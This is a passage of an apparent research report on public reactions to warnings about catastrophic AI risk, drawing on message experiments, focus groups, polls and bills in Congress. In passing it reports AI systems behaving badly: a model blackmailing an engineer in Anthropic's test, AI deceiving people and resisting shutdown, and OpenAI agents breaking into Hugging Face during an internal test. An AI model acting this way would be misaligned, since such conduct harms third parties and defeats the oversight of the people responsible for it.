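Some critics of extinction warnings worry less that the warnings breed fatalism than that they distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

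Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would see different content in the same style.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce this result. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people think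 AI was more capable of causing present harms.

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With the usual 5% threshold, three or four would be expected to look significant even if none were true.

The experiments cannot settle whether talk of extinction crowds out other AI problems in politics, because people can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made the more modest claim that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones.

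Another result suggests that some participants did not take extinction literally. Participants considered present harms more likely than extinction, but rated the two about equally for the impact they would have if they happened. Someone who pictured the end of humanity would presumably rate it far worse than biased software. The researchers measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including support for AI policy and feelings towards AI, but not whether people thought anyone could prevent a catastrophe.

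### Stories with a victim

The invented engineer in the blackmail test was a memorable character, and a story about one person may frighten readers more than a statistic does. Researchers tested this for an undergraduate honours thesis, using short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. They wrote two versions of each story, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem.

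The researchers recruited 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia, asked how concerned they were about AI risks, gave each of them one story and asked again. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after the stories about a victim, which people also found more vivid. The difference between the two versions is good evidence that stories about a victim raise concern more, because the researchers assigned the stories at random. The general rise is weaker evidence that the stories themselves raised concern, because everyone read something alarming and so there was no comparison group.

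The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. The others came from news reports. A story can apparently be compelling even if the danger it describes has never occurred. This is useful for people who warn about unprecedented risks, but it also means that readers' concern is a poor guide to whether an event was real. The researchers measured only concern, so their results don't show whether the stories frightened readers into acting, such as by writing to a senator, or into giving up.

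### Surveys before and after a message

Other studies survey people about AI before and after showing them a message, without a control group. Any change in their answers may come from the message, but it may also come from people guessing what the researchers hope to find or thinking harder about a question the second time.

In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, the advocacy group Existential Risk Observatory reports showing real articles and videos to 500 American and Dutch participants in late 2022. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. For a follow-up in April 2023, *AI X-Risk in the News*, the group showed each of 350 Americans one of seven news items. Average concern rose after all seven, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

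An essay in Time by Yudkowsky, one of the least compromising writers on the subject, raised estimates of the chance of extinction more than any other item, by 11 percentage points. Items from outlets people trusted tended to have larger effects. Only 50 people saw each item, so the ranking is unreliable.

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts and then asked how it had affected them. Of these, 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But asking people how a text changed their minds encourages them to report a change, and 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives. Wilson also misread an "effect size" as showing a moderate impact on concern. It measures how much the four texts differed from one another in their effect, and those differences could be due to chance.

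#### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

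Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the smallest possible rise from 50% was to 70%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

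Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to show how experts respond.

Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation cannot separate persuasion from social pressure, and the researchers acknowledge that people who had just listened to Soares might have felt they ought to give a higher number. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimate was far above the 5% that a typical AI researcher gave in answer to a similar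 question in 2023.

The survey told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so an answer of 70% is not necessarily fatalistic. To identify fatalists, the researchers would also have needed to ask for an estimate that assumed governments would intervene. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. This suggests that most of the audience did not leave thinking the effort would be pointless.

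### The Hugging Face incident in focus groups

The message-testing firm Engagious used a real disclosure in its research. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see how they react to each part of a message.

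In late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced their warnings with an account of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

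Engagious gives no scores or number of participants, and it used no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The incident may well have made the difference, but these focus groups cannot prove it. Participants also heard an incomplete version of events. Engagious writes that the full extent of the incident came to light between the two rounds, but OpenAI published its full report on August 26, six days after the last session.

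Participants in the July groups supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The script had also covered jobs, privacy and harm to children, so they had other reasons to want rules. If the result holds more widely, campaigners can ask for safety tests without first convincing everyone that AI could kill them.

Some liberals in August doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government could enforce them. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Such low confidence in government can lead to fatalism, but it can also lead someone to ask for better inspectors. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. People with constructive concern often doubt one remedy and want another in this way.

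All of these groups heard about the danger and the proposed laws in the same session. Readers of OpenAI's July notice learned about the danger but not about any law they could support, and they might have reacted differently.

### The argument that extinction messages fail

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction will not mobilise the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They still want governments to reduce the risk of extinction. They hope that anger about present harms will lead to independent audits, safety tests and liability laws, which would also help against catastrophic risks.

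Their argument starts from three claims about psychology:

- *Mortality avoidance*: people defend themselves against reminders of death, so they will dismiss a message that says everyone may die.
- *Exponential growth bias*: people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so they will find forecasts of rapid AI progress unrealistic.
- *Lack of personal reference*: people engage most with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

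If all three are true, extinction warnings would mainly cause denial, disbelief and indifference. None of these is fatalism.

#### Mortality avoidance

The first claim comes from *terror management theory*, which holds that people cope with the knowledge of their own death by holding on to their self-esteem and their view of the world. In a typical experiment, researchers ask some participants to write about dying, then check whether this group defends its existing beliefs more strongly than the other participants do. The theory has a large literature, but the evidence for it is disputed. A replication project at about 20 laboratories failed to reproduce one of the theory's best-known results, and defenders of the theory objected to how the project analysed its data.

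Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to messages about AI. The existing experiments are mostly evidence against this. The Oxford fear article and Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines both made people take the danger more seriously, whereas a strong defensive reaction should have made them reject it.

However, researchers paid or invited participants to read the messages. These experiments could not have detected whether people who avoid reminders of death would skip such articles at home. Still, Coxon's posts reached a huge audience, so many people look at such warnings, at least briefly.

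#### Exponential growth bias

Good evidence shows that people underestimate exponential growth, which could easily make them too relaxed about a graph of AI progress. But most warnings don't ask readers to extrapolate from a graph. Coxon's posts gave a date, the end of the decade, which readers can understand without calculating anything. The bias might make that date harder to believe, but Trippenbach and colleagues do not test this.

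#### Lack of personal reference

The third claim has the most support. People responded more strongly to stories about a single victim, and participants in the August focus groups found catastrophic risks more plausible after hearing about a real break-in. But both results suggest that campaigners can make an unfamiliar danger concrete without switching to another topic. Trippenbach and colleagues published their paper in November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face incident gave campaigners a real example.

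They cite *The Day After* as a film that mobilised the public, and attribute its success to people in 1983 still remembering the Second World War. But surveys at the time found little such effect, so the film may have been less successful than they suggest.

#### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues also surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last.

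This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, is a good way to rank messages, but it cannot show whether any of them works. Suppose 10% of people would write to their representative without seeing a message. Two quite different sets of results would produce the same ranking:

| Message | People who write, case A | People who write, case B |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 10% | 10% |
| Jobs | 30% | 30% |
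| Children | 28% | 28% |
| Extinction | 20% | 5% |

The extinction message comes last in both cases, but it doubles the number of letters in case A and halves it in case B. Only an experiment with a control group could show which case is closer to the truth. In the Oxford experiment, which had a control group, an article about catastrophe increased support for regulation, but the experiment measured opinions rather than letters.

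The test therefore measured the messages' relative appeal, not fatalism. A person who picked an extinction message as least likely to make them act might have thought extinction inevitable, but might also have thought it absurd or cared more about their job. People are also not very good at predicting what will persuade them.

Jobs may be a less promising theme than the ranking implies. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people seldom saw a connection between political action and the risk to their own jobs, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

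Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk, and a co-author works for the campaign agency Blue State. Their organisations could run the kind of campaign they recommend, which is a reason to check their conclusions carefully but does not make them wrong. They argue against warning people of mortal danger, although they say that early warnings of this kind moved them to act.

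### Whether anyone has measured fatalism

The strongest published claim about AI messages and fatalism is in FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide that advises communicators to distinguish AI from human thinking because doing so "reduces fatalism and fear". FrameWorks, a think tank that studies how to talk about social issues, describes its research in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The research included three survey experiments on a total of 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023.

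The experiments were about bias in AI, but their design was close to what is needed to answer this report's question. Some participants read only a criticism of how companies and government handle AI, while others read the same criticism followed by a description of a better future with rules for companies. The questionnaires asked whether participants thought government, companies or society as a whole could reduce bias in AI. The answers could have shown whether criticism without a remedy makes people feel powerless.

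However, the experimental results that the FrameWorks Institute published as evidence for its advice do not support its claim about fatalism. They show, for example, that explaining how many people it takes to build and run AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% to 6%. They don't cover whether people thought anyone could fix the problem, and the questionnaires did not ask about fear. The institute may have based the claim on interviews and group discussions it also ran.

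The studies differ in how close they came to testing what a disclosure does:

| Study | Control group without a message | Real AI safety disclosure | Varied information about remedies | Measured belief that action would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford dissertation | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, for regulation |
| Battiston and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | No | No | No |
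| Stories with a victim | No | No | No | No |
| Kestin and Soares | No | No | No | No |
| Engagious | No | Yes | No | Only in discussion |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| FrameWorks Institute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but without published results |

No published experiment appears to have shown people a real disclosure from an AI company, varied the information they received about remedies, and then measured fatalism. Nobody therefore knows how many readers of the blackmail result or the Hugging Face notice became fatalists.

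Reading about an AI catastrophe usually makes people think the danger is greater, so denial is not the typical response among those who read the message. In the Oxford experiment, the fear article also increased support for regulation. If it made some readers fatalistic, either they were too few to outweigh the others or they supported regulation anyway. The second possibility is realistic, because people who think regulation is hopeless lose nothing by saying in a survey that they support it.

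A single article is therefore unlikely to make most readers give up on government, but a series of alarming stories like those of summer 2026 might have a larger effect. These experiments measured the response to only one message or event, usually within minutes.

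## Public opinion and political action after the 2025 and 2026 disclosures

Between July and September 2026, Americans heard one alarming story about AI after another, a kind of repeated exposure that no experiment had reproduced. Pollsters questioned thousands of people before, during and after those months and found that large majorities worried about AI and wanted the government to control it, but very few people counted it among their main political concerns. Hardly any pollsters asked whether people thought anything could still change the outcome, so the polls are only indirect evidence about fatalism.

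### How much of the news reached people

Test results can make people fatalistic only if people hear about them. The best evidence on how far the 2025 results spread is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The firm interviewed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, more than four months after Anthropic published the blackmail result. It asked them whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it later or never would. Just under half knew that AI could already deceive humans, and fewer knew that it could already act to stop people from shutting it down.

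Some of those who answered correctly may have guessed, or remembered a chatbot giving them a false answer, so the share who had heard of a particular safety test was probably smaller. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) came closer to naming the blackmail test but is less informative. In that survey, 63% said AI could become dangerous in the next few years, for instance by developing weapons or "blackmailing users". Because the question mentioned blackmail, their answers aren't evidence that they had read about the test.

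By early 2026 most people had heard at least something about AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, 48% had heard a lot about it, up from 26% in December 2022. But when Pew asked what type of AI came to mind first, 29% mentioned chatbots and fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents, the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face five months after the survey. Most participants in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of that incident.

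The people who knew most about AI's abilities did not seem resigned. Bryson Gillette's survey described "expert-level" AI as systems that pursue complex goals on their own and match skilled human experts at many tasks. Among people with the highest quiz scores, 86% expected companies to develop it, compared with 59% of the lowest scorers. The high scorers were also more likely to want development stopped for good or delayed until someone confirmed it was safe (71%, compared with 45%). In Turow and colleagues' 2015 privacy survey, by contrast, better-informed people were more likely to be resigned.

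The pattern doesn't prove that learning about deception makes people want restrictions. One quiz question was about deception, and anyone inclined to assume the worst about AI would have got it right without reading about safety tests. High scorers were also more likely to have been to college.

### The same questions before and after

Quinnipiac University's polling centre asked the same question about AI three times, so researchers can compare opinion before and after the events of summer 2026. In April 2025, 44% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share was 55% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, and 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. The two-point drop is smaller than the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error.

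The large rise therefore came before the Hugging Face incident. It came partly after the blackmail result, but over the same eleven months the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, so worry about jobs could explain the rise at least as well as worry about blackmail. The question is also a poor measure of concern about catastrophic risk. Someone who began to fear extinction in September might still have expected AI to help with their homework or tax return, and so given the same answer as in March.

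The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a better baseline because it surveyed mostly the same people twice, in February and March and again between June 16 and July 19. The second round ended two days before OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was also roughly stable, going from 42% to 39%.

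However, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. OpenAI's announcement did not contribute to this shift in opinion on one part of AI policy. The research on efficacy suggests that data centres might be easier to mobilise against than superintelligence partly because residents can see the site and local officials can often refuse permission to build on it.

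Other trends also started before the summer or show no jump after it:

- Pew found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said it was developing too fast in an AP-NORC poll in late September. Pew had also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Among people who gave an opinion, Pew's figure was 75%, so the two polls contain no sign of a surge in worry about the pace.
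- In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. It had been 40% in 2023, before the blackmail test and the break-in.
- In Britain, King’s College London found that the share who saw more risks than benefits in AI had risen from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described worry as still growing after the September warnings.

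None of these questions mentioned extinction or loss of control. Most of the polls that did were first run in September, so they have no earlier results for comparison.

### The September polls

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 American adults for Politico within about a week of Coxon's resignation. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) summarises the results, and the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the dates and a fuller breakdown. CBS News followed with *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) on September 18, and AP-NORC and Quinnipiac released their results over the next three weeks.

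| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | September 13–15 | Risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Politico and Public First | September 13–15 | Pause development or carry on | Pause 48%, carry on 31% |
| CBS News | Published September 18 | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worried that they would |
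| AP-NORC (2,140 adults) | September 24–28 | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35% |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

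Support for pausing AI development ranges from 30% to just under two-thirds in US polls, probably because the polls offered different choices. Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development, and 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. If there is no option to slow down, some of that 47% will choose a pause and others will choose to carry on. Politico's poll found 48% in favour of a pause, while CBS News reported that people wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, which asked about each policy separately, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that AI was safe.

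Majorities of both Democratic and Republican voters were worried about AI. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. AP-NORC found a wider gap on pace, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI was developing too fast. On this evidence, American opinion on AI is still less partisan than opinion on climate change.

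#### What the answers say about fatalism

Landymore called the 17% who were almost certain of the danger "quite fatalistic". But people can be almost certain of a danger and still believe that something could reduce it, and Politico did not ask respondents about that.

Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is more useful, because people who had given up would have little reason to accept slower progress in return for standards. Since 73% of American adults were concerned about human survival and 86% backed the standards, at least 59% (73 + 86 − 100), and probably more, were concerned and still supported action.

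This is evidence against widespread fatalism, but not proof, because a fatalist could easily say yes to a pollster too. Quinnipiac would have learned more by also asking whether respondents thought the standards would make a catastrophe less likely.

Several polls show that people have little faith in government, which often contributes to fatalism. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. The distrust predates the summer's events, since The Washington Times (2026) reported similar distrust of both parties in an NBC News poll of registered voters in March.

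But people who doubt the government often want it to do more. Quinnipiac found in March that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. If that poll and Pew's both represent the public accurately, at least 41% of adults wanted more regulation and expected the government to be bad at it. The AI polls don't show whether these people's doubts were constructive or fatalistic, a distinction Marlon and colleagues made in their climate survey.

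### Low priority and little control

The strongest sign that worry about AI might not lead to political pressure is a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

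The headline goes too far, because a voter could care a great deal about AI and still care more about two other issues. Even so, expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made very little difference to whether voters treated it as a priority. About 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about 5% put AI in their top two. Both the 7% and 5% figures are rough because of rounding.

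Pew's surveys offer separate evidence that many Americans feel powerless over AI. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found that 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and about 60% wanted more. In a late June survey about health care, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 53% felt they had little or no say over whether their provider used AI, and 63% wanted more.

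These questions are about personal control, so they don't measure what people believe a whole country could do about a catastrophe. Wanting more say is also very different from resignation in the everyday sense.

### Why worried people might not act

At least four explanations could account for why people say that AI may end humanity and then vote on other issues. They may be fatalists, hold the belief weakly, think the danger is a long way off, or have more urgent problems. Each explanation predicts different answers to other questions.

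Bryson Gillette's survey suggests that fatalism was not the main reason, because many people who expected superhuman AI still wanted AI regulated. The survey defined "superhuman" AI as systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Two-thirds of adults expected companies to develop it, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, so roughly 40% or more must have held both views. Expecting superhuman AI is not quite the same as expecting a disaster, but talk of inevitability is supposed to encourage this kind of belief, and the belief had not put most people off regulation.

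Shallow belief is a more plausible explanation. If people had firm opinions about extinction, small changes in wording should not matter much. Yet in October 2025, according to SmarterArticles, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, about twice the share who called extinction likely in Jain's poll seven months later. The polls differed in their samples and probably in their answer options, but a quarter of the country probably did not change its mind between them. More likely, many people had never thought about the question until a pollster asked it.

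Someone who sincerely believes that AI may kill them still has little reason to give up chatbots, because one person quitting does nothing noticeable to reduce the risk. This weakens SmarterArticles' further argument that the belief is shallow because people read about the danger and then ask a chatbot to draft an email.

The timing of the danger may matter too. Politico's pollsters asked about a risk that AI would "someday" destroy humanity, without giving a date. Bryson Gillette found that people expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI, and that few expected one to lead quickly to the other. Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as the two most exposed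 to AI. If AI ranks low because the danger seems distant, Coxon's deadline of the end of the decade should have moved it up people's lists of top issues. Nobody appears to have repeated the question about top issues soon enough afterwards to check.

The simplest explanation is that people have more urgent problems. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry about AI was losing his job to driverless trucks. Even people who think about extinction may be thinking of causes other than AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of respondents picked nuclear war and 34% picked climate change when asked to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction.

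SmarterArticles points out that health care topped Gallup's March 2026 list of national worries, with 61% worried a great deal, and that AI was not among the 16 topics. Because Gallup didn't include AI, the results don't show how worried the public was about it.

The parties may also have given voters little reason to rank AI highly as an issue. Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI, so a worried voter might reasonably decide that the choice between them would make no difference to AI, and vote on health care instead. That voter would be judging the two parties in one election, and a candidate with a clear AI policy could change that judgement.

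Many people support rules for AI, but few rank the issue as a high priority. This could be because they don't hold their belief in the danger firmly, they think the danger is far off, or they worry more about other problems. Fatalism fits the pattern least well, although no poll has tested it directly. Pollsters could settle much of the question by asking people who fear extinction but rank AI low how much they think strict limits would reduce the risk, and when they expect the danger to arrive.

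### Protest, avoidance and anxiety

Protests about AI safety have been small. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on February 28, 2026, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest such protest so far. The march took place months before the Hugging Face incident, so it isn't evidence of how people reacted to the incident. After the September warnings, a photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) showed what the caption called a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

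Most people don't protest about anything, so the London figure is weak support for SmarterArticles's conclusion that belief about AI has no effect on behaviour. Fiske found a similar gap between opinion and action on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Data centres are a more telling comparison. Ortutay and Sanders write that these were prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections, so AI could become a political issue when voters had a particular building to oppose.

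Far more people have changed their own use of AI. In King's College London's survey, 42% of British adults deliberately limited how much they used it. The most common reason was privacy, security and compliance, at 29%, followed by a preference for existing ways of working, at 22%. Among Americans who did not use chatbots, 60% told Pew in February that lack of interest was a major reason, and 54% said the same of concern about personal information. Pew's list of reasons didn't include catastrophic risk. Avoiding chatbots is therefore weak evidence of fear about dangerous models, and both surveys came before the break-in.

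Use of AI may have been falling already. Between Annenberg's two survey rounds, the share of Americans who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The change is close to what sampling error could produce, and students on summer holiday may account for part of it.

Reports of distress are harder to assess because nobody has counted the cases. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Coleman (2026) collects accounts from therapists. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, said talking about fears of AI had become a regular part of her working day, including with clients outside the technology industry. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, wrote of "techistential dread", the uncertainty over whether a new advance will help or hurt. Therapists meet people who are already seeking help, and Thompson's clients live close to the companies concerned, so neither account can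 show how common such distress is.

Anxiety doesn't imply fatalism either. Carol stopped reading the news out of fear, but a client who talks about the same fear in therapy is still facing it, and may leave better able to act. Some insiders responded differently. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon told the BBC about colleagues who were making contingency plans and had looked at rural property. Buying a remote house may protect the buyer, or feel as if it does, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

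Anger has grown along with worry. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half said they were worried, and 59% wanted strict regulation, while 25% wanted as little as possible. The anger suggests that the public has not given up, since people seldom stay angry about something they believe nobody could have done differently. But the figures don't show what people were angry about, and jobs or data centres are as likely as test results.

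### The response in Congress

Politicians and executives moved faster than the public. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that they would propose a ban on superintelligence and a pause in developing the most advanced models. This was five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have prompted the announcement, though the July break-in might have. According to SmarterArticles, they unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed. President Trump rejected the idea, saying he worried more about losing to China than about extinction.

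By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, and none has passed. They differ in how much they would demand of companies:

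- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

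A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, because the break-in happened during an internal test. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the unauthorised messages that its own staff saw in May, and liability would have given the company a stronger reason to follow them up. FRONTIER falls short of the binding standards that the 86% of Quinnipiac respondents probably had in mind.

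The bills also change what a worried person can do. In September, Forlini had no answer for the arts reporter who asked her what to do about AI. By December, Nina could write to her senator to support or oppose a particular bill and name the clause she cared about. It is unknown whether many people have done so. Any influence their letters had on the bills would be hard to isolate, because legislators also read the news, talk to researchers and watch each other.

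### Too many causes at once

The polls cannot isolate the effect of any one disclosure because too many events happened close together. When Public First began interviewing on September 13, respondents could already have heard about the break-in, OpenAI's admission, Anthropic's three incidents, the August reports, the proposed ban, Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's essay. Many had also spent the year reading about lost jobs and data centres. Politico's poll also has no earlier round to show whether the share who feared for humanity rose during those weeks.

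Comparing people who had heard of the break-in with people who hadn't would not solve the problem, because those who follow AI news closely were probably more worried to begin with, and they also hear about other AI news.

A survey already under way when news breaks can better measure the effect of that news. Researchers can compare people who answered in the days before an announcement with those who answered in the days after, since the two groups should otherwise be similar and little else will have changed. Annenberg nearly made this comparison possible by accident. It interviewed its last 668 people between July 7 and July 19, and another week of interviews would have included people who answered after OpenAI's announcement on July 21. Even then, the survey would have captured only the first reaction to OpenAI's milder July account, and its questions covered regulation and data centres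 but not whether anyone could still prevent a catastrophe.

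## Whether the public believes the companies

Most of the warnings Americans had heard by September 2026 came from companies that sell AI, or from their current and former employees. Health and climate warnings seldom come from people who sell the product in question, such as cigarettes or coal. Anthropic published the blackmail result when it released the model that produced it, so readers could fairly question its motives. Sceptics have suggested that danger makes a product look powerful, and that testers designed the experiment to produce headlines.

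### Danger as advertising

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that they imply AI is dangerous because it is the product of these men's genius. Such suspicion predates Coxon's resignation. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* reports that Andrew Deck of the Nieman Journalism Lab noted that some critics had called Anthropic's disclosures "spin" meant to make its newest model seem more capable.

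This objection doesn't require anyone to be lying. Ball writes that the technology companies now seem to believe their own myth. The blogger Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks that young researchers were frightened by "their own card tricks", and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk then used the fear to call for slower development. If so, evidence of sincerity, such as Coxon giving up his job, does not answer the objection, because a sincere warning can still be mistaken and useful to the company.

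One reply is that advertising AI as dangerous hurts its public image. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) explains that portraying AI this way helps a few companies raise money, by reinforcing the idea that only they can build it safely, but also frightens consumers. It cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. But a company that needs billions from investors might accept a worse public image.

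Marketing is a poor explanation for some disclosures, because they make the company look careless. The news that OpenAI's models could break into Hugging Face made the company look both powerful and careless. But few customers would be impressed to learn that OpenAI staff had seen unauthorised messages in May and the agents still attacked in July. Anthropic similarly admitted that a misunderstanding with a contractor had left its models connected to the internet.

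Companies publish reassuring results too. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4, the model in the blackmail test, Anthropic (2025) put the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". A company that only wanted its model to seem dangerous would not have written this. But a company that wanted to seem the safest maker of a dangerous technology might publish both alarming and reassuring results, so the marketing explanation is hard to refute. Even if that explanation is right, the results may still be true.

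### Tests designed for headlines

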